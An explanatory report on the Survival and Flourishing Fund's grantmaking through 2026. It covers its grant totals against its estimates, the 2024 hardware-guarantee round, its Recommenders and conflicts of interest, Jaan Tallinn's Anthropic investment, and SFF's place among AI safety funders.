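The other six rounds through 2025 exceeded their estimates by a fifth or more. An applicant could therefore have relied on the low end of an estimate, but the top end was a poor guide to how much SFF would give. A larger total doesn't mean better odds, since the 2026 Main Round gave 82 per cent more than the 2025 round, but a smaller share of the evaluated proposals won a recommendation.

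### Why SFF gives more than it announces

New donors explain why grants exceeded the announced sums in some rounds. The Future of Life Institute gave about $1.5 million in the second round of 2023, and Moskovitz apparently gave about $29 million in the 2026 Main Round. But Tallinn was the only donor in 2025 and in the main 2024 round, and grants were well above the announced sums in both.

SFF's spring estimate is a guess, because Tallinn doesn't settle his budget until the round ends in the autumn. This explains why the estimates are often wrong, but not why they are nearly always too low.

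SFF may be setting its estimates low on purpose, which would fit the record. In 2024, the top of its estimate was $15 million, although it had announced about $21 million in each of its 2023 rounds. In 2025, the top was $20 million, almost exactly the amount given in the main 2024 round. For the 2026 Main Round it was $28 million, after a year in which SFF had recommended more than $34 million. SFF has good reason to aim low, because applicants may hire people or turn down other money if they expect a large round. But SFF has not said that it does this on purpose, and it may simply have failed to foresee how fast Tallinn's giving would grow.

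Tallinn may also have spent more because there were more good applications. Mowshowitz thought the applications had improved between 2021 and 2024, but a list of further funding opportunities that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published after the 2025 round is better evidence. SFF reran the S-Process with imaginary budgets $5 million and $15 million larger than the real one to see where the extra money would go.

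Tallinn's curves for the Recommenders already covered the first $5 million, so the software could use them unchanged. They did not cover the next $10 million, so SFF divided that money among the Recommenders in proportion to the existing curves. SFF then published the results, leaving out any sum that was both under $100,000 and under a tenth of what the organisation had asked for.

The list has 55 entries. A few of them, with the total each would have received on top of its actual 2025 grant, are:

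| Recipient | With $5 million more | With $15 million more |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | $780,000 | $950,000 |
| Manifold for Charity | $580,000 | $780,000 |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | $360,000 | $510,000 |
| METR | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $90,000 | $840,000 |

The second column includes the first, so METR would have received $1.21 million more. Manifold for Charity and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI received nothing in the actual round. Together they would have received almost a fifth of the first $5 million, so both had come close to winning a grant.

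The Recommenders evidently still had uses for another $15 million after the round had already exceeded its estimate by 75 per cent. This helps explain why Tallinn would exceed an estimate, but it doesn't prove that the extra grants would have been good. Recommenders draw the lower parts of their curves less carefully because they don't expect the money to reach that far.

Part of the gap arises because SFF's 2025 total includes $9.71 million in matching pledges, some of which Tallinn may never have to pay. Even if no recipient had raised any money, the round would have come to about $25.2 million, which is above the estimate.

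### Yearly totals and the Initiative Committee

SFF also makes grants outside its rounds, so its yearly totals can be much larger than the round announcements suggest. The grants on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own list add up as follows, counting matching pledges in full:

| Year | Total |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.8 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.2 million |
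| 2023 | $31.2 million |
| 2024 | $40.6 million |
| 2025 | $34.3 million |
| **2019–2025** | **$151 million** |

Longterm Wiki's entry *Survival and Flourishing Fund* puts the total at just over $152 million. The twelve round announcements add up to only $146 million. They include $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants that SFF's list leaves out, but omit $16.6 million from the Initiative Committee that the list includes. Rounding, later changes and oversized early grants probably account for the small remaining differences.

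SFF set up the Initiative Committee in 2024. The committee picks its own recipients without applications, and SFC handles its payments. SFF told people who wanted to suggest a grant that they would probably do better to apply for a Speculation Grant and enter the normal round.

The committee made 28 grants in 2024, averaging almost $600,000. The largest was $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. Lightcone Infrastructure received $1.72 million for its general work. HitRecord, a media company founded by the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, received $1.2 million in two grants for an AI safety project. The committee also gave $1 million to the Signal Foundation, which supports the encrypted messaging app Signal, and $300,000 to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems.

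Some groups received far more than their grants from the main 2024 round. The Center for AI Safety and its political arm won about $2.77 million in that round. The Initiative Committee gave them another $2.3 million, and the hardware round added $22,000, for a total of about $5.1 million.

An organisation that Tallinn's advisers already know may not need to compete at all, which helps if its project can't wait for a round. But outsiders can't apply to the Initiative Committee, and its grants don't have to compete with 100 other proposals on the same Recommenders' curves. SFF lists no Initiative Committee grants for 2025 or 2026, though it warns that the latest recommendations may be missing.

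### The 2024 hardware round

SFF held a separate round in 2024 for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. These are security devices that would sit inside or next to an AI chip and make it follow agreed rules. A typical design would work like this:

1. A small, secure processor watches the instructions and data that pass through the AI chip.
2. It compares them with a rule, such as a limit on the computing power that one training run may use.
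3. If the work breaks the rule, it stops the chip. If not, it can sign a certificate that the chip's owner shows to a regulator.
4. A sealed case detects attempts to open or alter the device, and disables it.

The guarantee is "flexible" because the rules can change after the chip has been sold. Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the size of training runs. Neither wants foreign inspectors reading its models or military data, but a certificate could show that a data centre had kept to the cap without revealing anything else. Several of the restrictions Tallinn wants, including the off-switch, would be much easier to enforce with such a device.

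The idea has serious weaknesses. It does nothing about chips that lack the device, including all those already in use, and chipmakers have little reason to add it unless a law or a large customer requires it. Somebody must also control the updates. A government that could change the rules alone might use the device against its own citizens or to shut off a rival's data centres, so under many proposals several parties would have to approve each change.

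The round paid for early engineering:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Earendil, for security layers and standards | $1,342,000 |
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 |

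Nearly three-quarters of the money went to three companies, Earendil, Amodo Design and TamperSec. Tallinn provided $2.7 million, all of it to the companies. The Future of Life Institute gave its $1 million to universities and charities. Blake Borgeson, a biotechnology entrepreneur, contributed $0.4 million, spread across every grant.

The Initiative Committee spent another $900,000 on flexHEG prototypes that year, including $500,000 through the company Saturn Data. About $5 million can pay for prototypes, designs and attempts to break them, but it is far too little to develop a leading AI chip, so the work will matter only if a chipmaker or a government adopts it. Of the three companies, only TamperSec appears on SFF's 2026 list.

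### What the 2025 money paid for

About 86 per cent of the 2025 grant money went to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity, according to the forum post that sorted the grants by cause. The author looked at the websites of 89 organisations and assigned one or two causes to each, based on its work in the previous two years. The author's figure for AI, $29.4 million, is the midpoint between a low and a high estimate. The low estimate, $28.2 million, counts only organisations that work mainly or entirely on AI. The high estimate, $30.6 million, adds the full grant of every other organisation that does some AI work.

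The AI share is 82 per cent on the low estimate and 89 per cent on the high one. It is less certain than this narrow range suggests, because the author, who admits to not being an expert on most of the groups, based both estimates on a quick reading of many websites. Nearly all the grants are for "general support", which an organisation can spend on whatever it likes, so a group that works on both AI and pandemics might have spent its whole grant on either. In a less careful count for 2024, the author found about $15 million for AI, so the sum roughly doubled in a year.

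"AI" covers very different kinds of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not divide its grants this way, but a rough sort by each organisation's main activity gives these totals:

| Type of AI work | Rough total, 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, law and governance | $11 million | AI Policy Institute ($1.64 million); a technology policy centre at the RAND Corporation ($1.02 million) |
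| Technical research and training | $6–7 million | Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group ($706,000); Eisenstat Research Program ($593,000) |
| Public communication | $3.5 million | Tarbell Center for AI Journalism ($783,000); Center for Humane Technology ($468,000) |
| Forecasting | $3 million | AI Futures Project ($2.04 million); Metaculus ($750,000) |
| Evaluating models and companies | $2 million | METR ($548,000); AI Lab Watch ($371,000) |

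Many groups could go in more than one row. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute counts here as public communication, although it also does research and policy work. Still, the policy groups got so much more than the others that moving a few organisations would not change the order at the top.

This balance suits a donor who wants governments to restrict AI. Anyone who takes "AI safety funding" to mean money for laboratory scientists would misunderstand most of the round. The AI Futures Project received the largest grant of 2025 for describing how AI might develop over the next few years, which is both research and a way to persuade people.

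SecureDNA and SecureBio received nearly 90 per cent of the biosecurity total. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop people buying the makings of a dangerous virus, received $1.5 million. SecureBio, which works to prevent engineered pandemics, received $754,000.

### The 2026 results

By mid-November 2026, SFF had announced its final recommendations for the Main Round. The round totaled $63.64 million, more than SFF had expected to give in all its 2026 rounds and more than its first four years of grants combined.

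The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for 2026 has 115 entries, which add up to $63.1 million. Where it names two donors it also gives two sums, apparently in the same order. On that reading, the money divides like this:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, unconditional | $25.1 million | 40% |
| Tallinn, matching pledges | $9.0 million | 14% |
| Moskovitz | $29.0 million | 46% |

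Tallinn's share was $34.1 million, almost the same as in 2025, so Moskovitz's contribution accounts for nearly all of the increase. Even without it, the round would have ended about a fifth above the top of its estimated range.

Moskovitz contributed to 70 of the 115 grants and Tallinn to all of them, though some of Tallinn's contributions were token amounts. Dovetail, for instance, can receive $1 million from Moskovitz and $19,000 from Tallinn. Moskovitz gave nothing to several of the groups that received the most from Tallinn, including METR and the AI Futures Project. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) also lists both men among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, which uses the S-Process, as SFF does.

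These are the largest grants:

| Organisation | Tallinn, unconditional | Tallinn, matching | Moskovitz | Most it can receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $178,000 | $493,000 | $3,011,000 | $3,682,000 |
| Oath Technologies | $2,732,000 | – | $243,000 | $2,975,000 |
| Atlas Computing | $2,049,000 | – | $727,000 | $2,776,000 |
| METR | $775,000 | $1,426,000 | – | $2,201,000 |
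| Effective Institutions Project | $133,000 | $336,000 | $1,723,000 | $2,192,000 |
| AI Alignment Foundation | $29,000 | $277,000 | $1,541,000 | $1,847,000 |
| Palisade Research | $482,000 | – | $1,360,000 | $1,842,000 |

Oath Technologies and Atlas Computing were not on the 2025 list. Both receive their money through Convergent Research, a charity that helps set up new research organisations. Together, the two receive almost a fifth of Tallinn's unconditional money.

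A large grant in one round did not guarantee a grant in the next. Eight organisations won more than $1 million in 2025. Three of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI Policy Institute and RAND, have no grant of their own on the 2026 list. They may not have applied. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised millions from other donors in the meantime.

Most grants were much smaller than the largest ones. The median was about $330,000, up from about $240,000 in 2025. The smallest grant, $5,000, went to a Vanderbilt University group working on formal epistemology and AI safety.

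SFF has published no breakdown of the 2026 grants by cause. At least $5 million, or 8 per cent, went to groups that clearly work mainly on something other than AI safety. This includes about $1.6 million for SecureBio and SecureDNA and about $2.1 million for groups working on ageing and longevity. Another $7.4 million went to five organisations that combine AI with other work or serve several causes, including Lightcone Infrastructure and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. AI's share was therefore probably between 80 and 92 per cent, similar to 2025, but the sum for AI rose from about $29 million to more than $50 million because the total was much larger.

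On 21 November, SFF's list had no grants marked as coming from the three theme rounds, whose results were due by the end of the month. If grants from those rounds total the estimated $6–12 million, SFF's rounds will have awarded about $70–76 million in 2026.

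## Who holds the power to decide, and conflicts of interest

Tallinn has more power over an SFF round than anyone else, because he helps choose the Recommenders, decides how much to trust each of them and can change the result. The Recommenders still have a lot of influence, because the software divides his money according to their curves.

### Who decides what

| Decision | Who makes it | What SFF's 2025 announcement includes | What it omits |
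|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the Recommenders | SFF, with Tallinn | Nine of the twelve names | Who else SFF considered |
| Scoring the applications | The Recommenders | The sum each track recommended for each applicant | Each Recommender's curves |
| Setting the final grants | Tallinn | The final sums | His own curves and any late changes |

Outsiders know least about how SFF chooses the Recommenders. In 2021, Tallinn asked people he thought would do the job well whether they wanted to take part. He then picked the final group partly by a few rules of thumb and partly at random, aiming for varied views and a mix of new and returning members. The randomness made it harder for anyone to arrange a particular panel, but the panel could only include people Tallinn had already thought of.

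In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund named as recommenders Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares, Nathan Labenz and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the Main Track; Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman on the Fairness Track; and Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz on the Freedom Track. Two other Main Track recommenders and one other Freedom Track recommender chose to stay anonymous.

The three anonymous Recommenders probably had a lot of influence. If each directed an average share of their track's money, together they directed about $9.7 million, more than a quarter of the round. Anonymity protects them from lobbying and the anger of rejected applicants, and some good evaluators might refuse to serve without it. But outsiders can't check whether an anonymous Recommender has ties to an applicant, so they have to trust SFF to check.

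The gap between the Freedom and Fairness Recommenders' totals in 2025 suggests that Tallinn's trust in a Recommender matters even more than who is on the panel. SFF also lets him talk to Recommenders outside the process as much as he likes. A Recommender who explains a choice well to him in private could therefore direct more money, and the other Recommenders might never hear the explanation.

Moskovitz's arrival in 2026 reduced Tallinn's control, since an applicant who failed to impress one donor could still do well with the other.

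### What happens when a Recommender knows the applicant?

A person has a conflict of interest when they make a decision on someone else's behalf and a private interest, such as a salary, an investment or a close friendship, could influence it. They may still decide honestly. Organisations have rules about conflicts because outsiders can't see people's motives and people often misjudge their own.

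The 2021 round had a clear procedure:

1. Recommenders looked through the list of applicants and declared any conflicts.
2. At their first meeting, they voted on the declared conflicts. They voted again if a new one came up later.
3. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion.
4. That Recommender could not give the applicant any money.

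These are sensible rules, though Mowshowitz thought the last one mattered less than people might expect. In the S-Process, one keen supporter can be enough to fund a project, so if one Recommender had to stand aside, another could often fund it instead.

The rules also work better for jobs than for friendships. A salary is easy to declare, but in a small field almost everyone has worked, argued or socialized with almost everyone else. The Recommenders had to decide which of these ties were serious, and people in the same circle may find them all fairly normal. Mowshowitz advised applicants that year, among other things, to associate with insiders "without generating clear conflicts of interest".

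A Recommender who takes no part in decisions about their employer can still affect how much it receives. Suppose Anna can't fund the laboratory she works for. Another Recommender, Ben, has $300,000 left. He plans to give it to a charity that needs exactly that much, and the laboratory is his second choice. If Anna funds the charity first, Ben's money goes to the laboratory. Anna may sincerely believe the charity deserves the money, and she has broken no rule. The only way to remove this influence would be to exclude anyone whose employer has applied, which would rule out many of the people who know the field best.

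SFF's 2025 announcement does not mention Recommenders recusing themselves, so readers can't tell how many stood aside from any given application, or whether the 2021 rules still applied.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025

Bourgon and Soares both lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which applied to the round in which they were Recommenders. SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, the third-largest sum of the year. The Freedom Recommenders accounted for $1,561,000 of this and the Main Recommenders for $46,000. None came from the Fairness Recommenders or the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

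Bourgon and Soares were on the Main Track, so they can have directed at most $46,000, or 3 per cent of the money, to their own institute. If the 2021 rules still applied, they directed none of it, and the other four people on their track directed the $46,000. Outside donors also affected how much the institute received, because $1,392,000 of the total was a matching pledge, and the institute raised enough to claim all of it.

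The figures are therefore good evidence that Bourgon and Soares didn't use their seats to fund their own institute. They don't show whether the two took part in discussions about it, whether their colleagues found it awkward to criticise an organisation whose leaders they met regularly, or whether Tallinn changed the sum at the end.

The grant also has an ordinary explanation. The institute wants to halt the development of advanced AI, Tallinn wants governments to restrict it, and at least one Freedom Recommender evidently thought highly of the institute's work. Tallinn's connection to the institute is much older than SFF. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that he was sceptical about the danger of AI until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder. The institute would probably have had a sympathetic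 Funder whoever was on the panel.

Serving on the panel may have cost the institute money. If SFF counts a recused panel member as giving a value of zero, two recusals would lower the institute's average in the Synthetic Mean Recommender by a sixth. If SFF leaves recused members out of the average, the recusals have no effect. SFF doesn't explain in the announcement which method it uses.

The Eisenstat Research Program won $593,000, including $251,000 from the Main Recommenders, and half of its money was to go through MIRI as the receiving charity. A fiscal sponsor gains little from such a grant but has some interest in the result, so reasonable people could disagree about whether its leaders should recuse themselves.

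SFF could answer most of these questions by adding one column to its table of recommendations, showing how many Recommenders recused themselves from each application. This would not reveal who they were, though for a very small organisation the number might help people guess, and SFF could leave it out in those cases.

### Does a small circle fund itself?

Critics of this kind of grantmaking worry about more than single grants. Their argument goes roughly like this:

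1. Tallinn and SFF choose Recommenders and Speculators mostly from people they know or know of.
2. Those people often know the applicants, or share their views.
3. Evaluators trust projects more when they know the people involved.
4. Money therefore tends to go to people inside the circle, who gain experience and reputation and become the next evaluators.
5. As a result, outsiders with equally good projects lose.

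The first two premises are largely true. The 2021 Recommenders included Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, and Beth Barnes, who later founded METR. Both organisations have since won large grants from SFF. Careers in the field also overlap. When Tallinn wanted someone he trusted on Anthropic's board, he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who had led MIRI before moving to Open Philanthropy, the main distributor of Moskovitz's money.

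Mowshowitz's admission that he relied on people he trusted also supports the third premise. In 2021, more than half of the money went to groups whose applications openly associated them with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. SFF has no formal connection to the movement, but Mowshowitz, who does not belong to it, thought reputations and relationships within it had strongly influenced the decisions. He also praised the other Recommenders for taking the work seriously and cooperating honestly.

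Defenders of SFF can point out that few people can judge whether a proposal on the mathematical foundations of AI agents makes sense, and that most of them work in the field. A panel of outsiders might be impartial but easy to fool. This shortage of experts is a strong reason to accept some conflicts of interest, but it doesn't justify keeping them private. It also applies much less to AI policy or journalism, where many qualified people have never worked for an AI safety group.

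Rotating panel members stops any one person from controlling the money for years, and it lets a group that one panel dislikes try again with another. But it helps less than it seems to, because Mowshowitz served in 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026, and new members who come from the same circle may bring the same assumptions.

SFF's openness about results is a better defence. Without its figures for each track, nobody outside SFF could have worked out that the MIRI money came almost entirely from people on another track. But the figures cover only successful applicants, so they can't show whether better proposals from outsiders failed.

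Tallinn can also reasonably argue that he doesn't owe every applicant the impartiality of a government office, because the money is his. He could give it all to his friends, and inviting applications from strangers is already fairer than that. But SFF invites people to spend days writing proposals, so it owes them a fair reading. Fairness also serves Tallinn's own goals, because his money buys less safety if personal connections have too much influence over the grants.

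The circle therefore exists, but the last step of the argument is unproven. SFF could test it by giving outside experts 20 successful and 20 unsuccessful proposals with the names removed. If the experts could not tell which group was better, or preferred the rejected proposals, SFF would have good reason to recruit more widely. The test would be imperfect, because a team's record is often the best reason to fund it, and experts can sometimes guess who wrote a proposal.

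### Tallinn's investments in AI companies

Tallinn earned much of his fortune from the AI industry, which he wants governments to restrain. He was an early investor in DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and served on its board. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

Some accounts, including *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020), also list Tallinn as an early backer of OpenAI. Semafor's later interview gives more detail: he offered to pay for OpenAI's safety research but in the end put no money into the company. Kahn also reports that Tallinn was both an investor in and a donor to Faculty, a British AI company. He owned just under 9 per cent of it and gave it cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 for work on making AI fair, private and easier to understand. He argued that the same work could make it safer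 to use systems more intelligent than people. A gift can raise the value of the donor's own shares, but with such a small stake this would have been a poor way to make money.

Jaan Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is far more important. In 2019 a business publication estimated his fortune at $900 million. After Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public in November 2026, an estimate put his assets at €15.5 billion, according to *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026) in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости. Anthropic accounts for most of his wealth, the compilers of Estonia's rich list said on Äripäev's radio programme *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal*.

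Tallinn's explanation for investing was that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". An AI company will get its money from somebody, he reasoned, so it is better if a worried investor supplies it and uses the position to argue for caution. This makes sense if two things are true:

- the company could have raised about as much without him, so that his money does not speed it up;
- he gains enough influence to change what the company does.

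The two conditions are hard to meet together, because an investor usually has much influence over a company only if the company can't easily replace them, and in that case their money is helping it grow. Accounts differ on who made the first approach at Anthropic. Semafor reports that Tallinn contacted Dario Amodei, one of the founders, as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Amodei was looking for investors and approached Tallinn among others. If Amodei had several willing investors, Tallinn's money probably made less difference to Anthropic's growth, but he also had less power to set conditions.

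Tallinn's critics say that he helped speed up the race he warns about. Another well-funded laboratory gives the others more reason to hurry, even if it is more careful than they are. Tallinn himself told Semafor that he was glad to have a company focused on safety, but added that "this is proliferation".

By April 2023 Tallinn thought the strategy had not worked. "Plan A failed," he said. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded did not sign the open letter asking for a six-month pause. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company's policy is not to sign petitions. Tallinn complained that people in the industry worried in private but avoided doing anything about it in public. He still considered Anthropic much more concerned with safety than the other laboratories, and credited it with holding back its chatbot Claude while it dealt with safety problems.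 But he was not sure that Anthropic, or anyone else, should be building such systems.

Nobody can know what would have happened without Tallinn's investment in Anthropic. The company's founders were well known and might have found the money elsewhere, perhaps a few months later, and such a short delay in 2021 would probably have mattered little. The investment gave Tallinn billions of dollars that he can spend on preventing harm from AI, but he had given away only a small part of that by the end of 2026. His $34.1 million in the Main Round was about 0.2 per cent of his estimated fortune. If he eventually spends most of the money well, the investment may turn out to have done more good than harm, though he could not have counted on such a large return when he made it.

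### Can an investor pay for the watchdogs?

Tallinn has so much money in one AI company that he has a conflict of interest whenever he pays people to judge AI companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentator's newsletter article, makes this complaint about SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. The article says that Tallinn is SaferAI's primary funder and attends Anthropic's board meetings as an observer, and that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects that include its rating method. It also says that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy.

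The article acknowledges that SaferAI has lowered some ratings, which suggests that SaferAI is not simply favoring the companies. The article objects to the arrangement itself, which it compares to an early investor in a drug company paying the institute that tests the company's drug. The institute would have to disclose the connection even if it reviewed the drug harshly.

The comparison is fair on disclosure. SFF's list makes the payment public, and newspapers have written a great deal about Tallinn's Anthropic shares, but a journalist who reads a rating may not know about either. SaferAI could fix this by stating both facts next to its ratings.

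It is less clear that Tallinn should stop funding such groups. SFF recommended $311,000 for SaferAI in 2025, of which $307,000 came from the Freedom Recommenders, so other people judged the application first. That protects SaferAI somewhat, but Tallinn decides how much money those people direct. The best protection would be several large donors with different interests. In the 2026 round, for example, METR's money comes only from Tallinn.

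Tallinn's investments could also influence which laws he supports. A 1 per cent rise in his fortune would be worth about five times what he committed to the 2026 Main Round. But several of the restrictions he favours would probably make him poorer. A cap on the computing power used in training would directly limit Anthropic, and a global off-switch could halt its main business. Milder rules might make him richer, because a large company can easily afford to certify its data centres and label its products, while a small competitor might struggle. If he began to fund work on the mild rules and neglect the strict ones, there would be more reason to suspect that his investments were influencing him. So far, he has continued to fund groups that want to stop the development of the most powerful AI altogether.

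Tallinn's dependence on Anthropic also makes future rounds less secure. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI, and asks what would happen if the leading laboratories lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. If Anthropic makes up four-fifths of Tallinn's €15.5 billion, such a crash would leave him with about €5.6 billion. That is enough to repeat his 2026 contribution every year for well over a century, though he might not want to sell shares at a low price. One commenter on Chen's questions thought a crash might not matter much, because AI safety money would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

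### Do wealthy donors manufacture the fear of AI?

Tallinn's political critics accuse him and other donors of creating public alarm about AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. By her count at the time, they had spent more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI.

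The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, similarly argues that a well-funded network shaped the debate about existential risk and influenced research, public discussion and politics. Its main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes.

As critics say, a few people supply a large share of the money, and some of it pays for persuasion. In SFF's 2025 round, about half of the AI money went to policy, law and public communication. A donor who funds campaigns, draft laws and journalism should expect questions about his aims.

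SFF's grants from 2019 to 2025 add up to $151 million, at most about 15 per cent of Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion, and some went to other causes such as biosecurity. Any such total also depends heavily on what it includes. For example, a grant to a computer scientist who tests whether models deceive their users counts as spending on AI risk but does little to frighten the public.

The claim that donors manufactured the fear is much harder to support. Sacks was talking about distrust of AI in general, while Weiss-Blatt's figures concern work on existential risk. Even if donors had paid for all the writing about extinction, that would not explain distrust that comes from expecting to lose a job to AI or from getting bad advice from a chatbot.

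The source of the money also doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Tobacco companies funded misleading research on smoking and charities funded accurate research, and in both cases people had to check the evidence. Tallinn is unlikely to have invented the worry for profit, since he took it up in 2009, long before Anthropic existed. Open Philanthropy, which Weiss-Blatt identified as a major source of the money, also rejected the criticism.

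Opponents of strict AI regulation also have wealthy donors. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes it, started with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, about three times what SFF recommended in all of 2025. But by October 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the group had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while political groups that support AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. It also reported that voters wanted AI regulation. If so, the industry's $100 million had not won over the public, which is a reason to doubt that Tallinn and his fellow donors could simply buy public support.

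## How much $20–40 million counts in the AI safety funding of 2026

The $20–40 million that SFF announced in the spring is 1 to 2 per cent of what the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. The Main Round's final $63 million raises SFF's share to about 3.5 per cent. But most of the larger funders pick their own recipients, and SFF is the largest funder that lets anyone apply.

### The other funders

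The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which the funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November, compares what each funder gave in 2025 with what it expected to give in 2026. The 2026 figures mix completed grants with plans and guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million | Its plan for all catastrophic risks |
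| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | The *Bulletin*'s estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target it has since taken off its website |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit that includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million | Its plan, with over $60 million raised by August |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Main Round results, including matching pledges |
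| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Private communications |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million | Mostly estimates |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1,852 million** | |

SFF's giving nearly doubled, but its share of the total fell from about 6 per cent to 3.5 per cent. These percentages are rough because some money appears in two rows. For example, Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, also supplied $29 million of SFF's round and some of the money for Lightcone Commons.

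Coefficient Giving has granted far more than SFF, even counting only the grants it has made public. By autumn its database listed $287 million in 2026 grants from its two funds for AI and other catastrophic risks. The database leaves out at least three grants, worth at least $240 million together. One of them, $160 million for the research group Resolution, is four times the top of SFF's original estimate and two and a half times the Main Round's final total.

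Another goes to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The *Bulletin* puts it at more than $70 million over two years, which is also more than SFF's whole Main Round. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) gives $36 million. The two figures would agree if the $36 million covers one year.

By late September, the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $815 million in commitments and paid out nearly $200 million. Those figures cover all its programmes, including medical research. In June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", the programme that includes AI safety. By 1 November it had not published a list of these grants.

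The largest sums are still pledges or projections. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of theirs. At that valuation, 5 per cent of the company is worth about $75 billion.

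In September, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Most of that money may go to hospitals, universities and other causes. But if AI safety received 1 per cent, that would be $400 million a year, more than six times the size of SFF's round.

Manifund also runs a grant database called Trace. *Announcing Trace* reports $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003, from more than 700 funders. SFF says it has organised about $216 million since 2019, which would be nearly 8 per cent of that total. The comparison is rough because some of SFF's grants were for other causes and Trace includes some grants for animal welfare.

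Trace has other gaps. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some totals are guesses because the funders don't report their giving. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, it estimates $47 million in giving over the years but can list individual grants for only 9 per cent of that.

The table also leaves out most government money and the safety research that AI companies pay for themselves. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a £27 million programme that the institute leads. Nvidia has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to safety and security researchers in Britain. Including all such spending would make SFF's share even smaller.

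### What SFF adds at the margin

A funder's share is the fraction of total funding it supplies, while its marginal value is the difference its money makes. Marginal value depends on how good the projects are and whether other donors would have funded them anyway, so a small funder can have a higher marginal value than a large one.

The value of a grant can be written as:

value = G × [(1 − r) × v + r × w]

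G is the size of the grant, and r is the fraction of it that other donors would have given if this funder had not. Each dollar does v units of good at the recipient. Because this funder made the grant, the other donors spend that money elsewhere, where each dollar does w units of good.

For example, suppose a laboratory does 5 units of good with each dollar. If nobody else would have funded it, a $500,000 grant is worth 2.5 million units. If other donors would have supplied 80 per cent of the money, the grant adds $100,000 to the laboratory's funding and frees $400,000 for those donors' next-best option. If that option does 2 units of good per dollar, the grant is worth 1.3 million units.

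The best argument for SFF's marginal value is that strangers can apply to it. Coefficient Giving finds most of its recipients through its own research, although it invites applications for some kinds of work. Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis also mostly find their own recipients, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application process for AI safety money. The funders in the table that take general applications expected to give about $142 million in 2026, and SFF accounts for 45 per cent of that.

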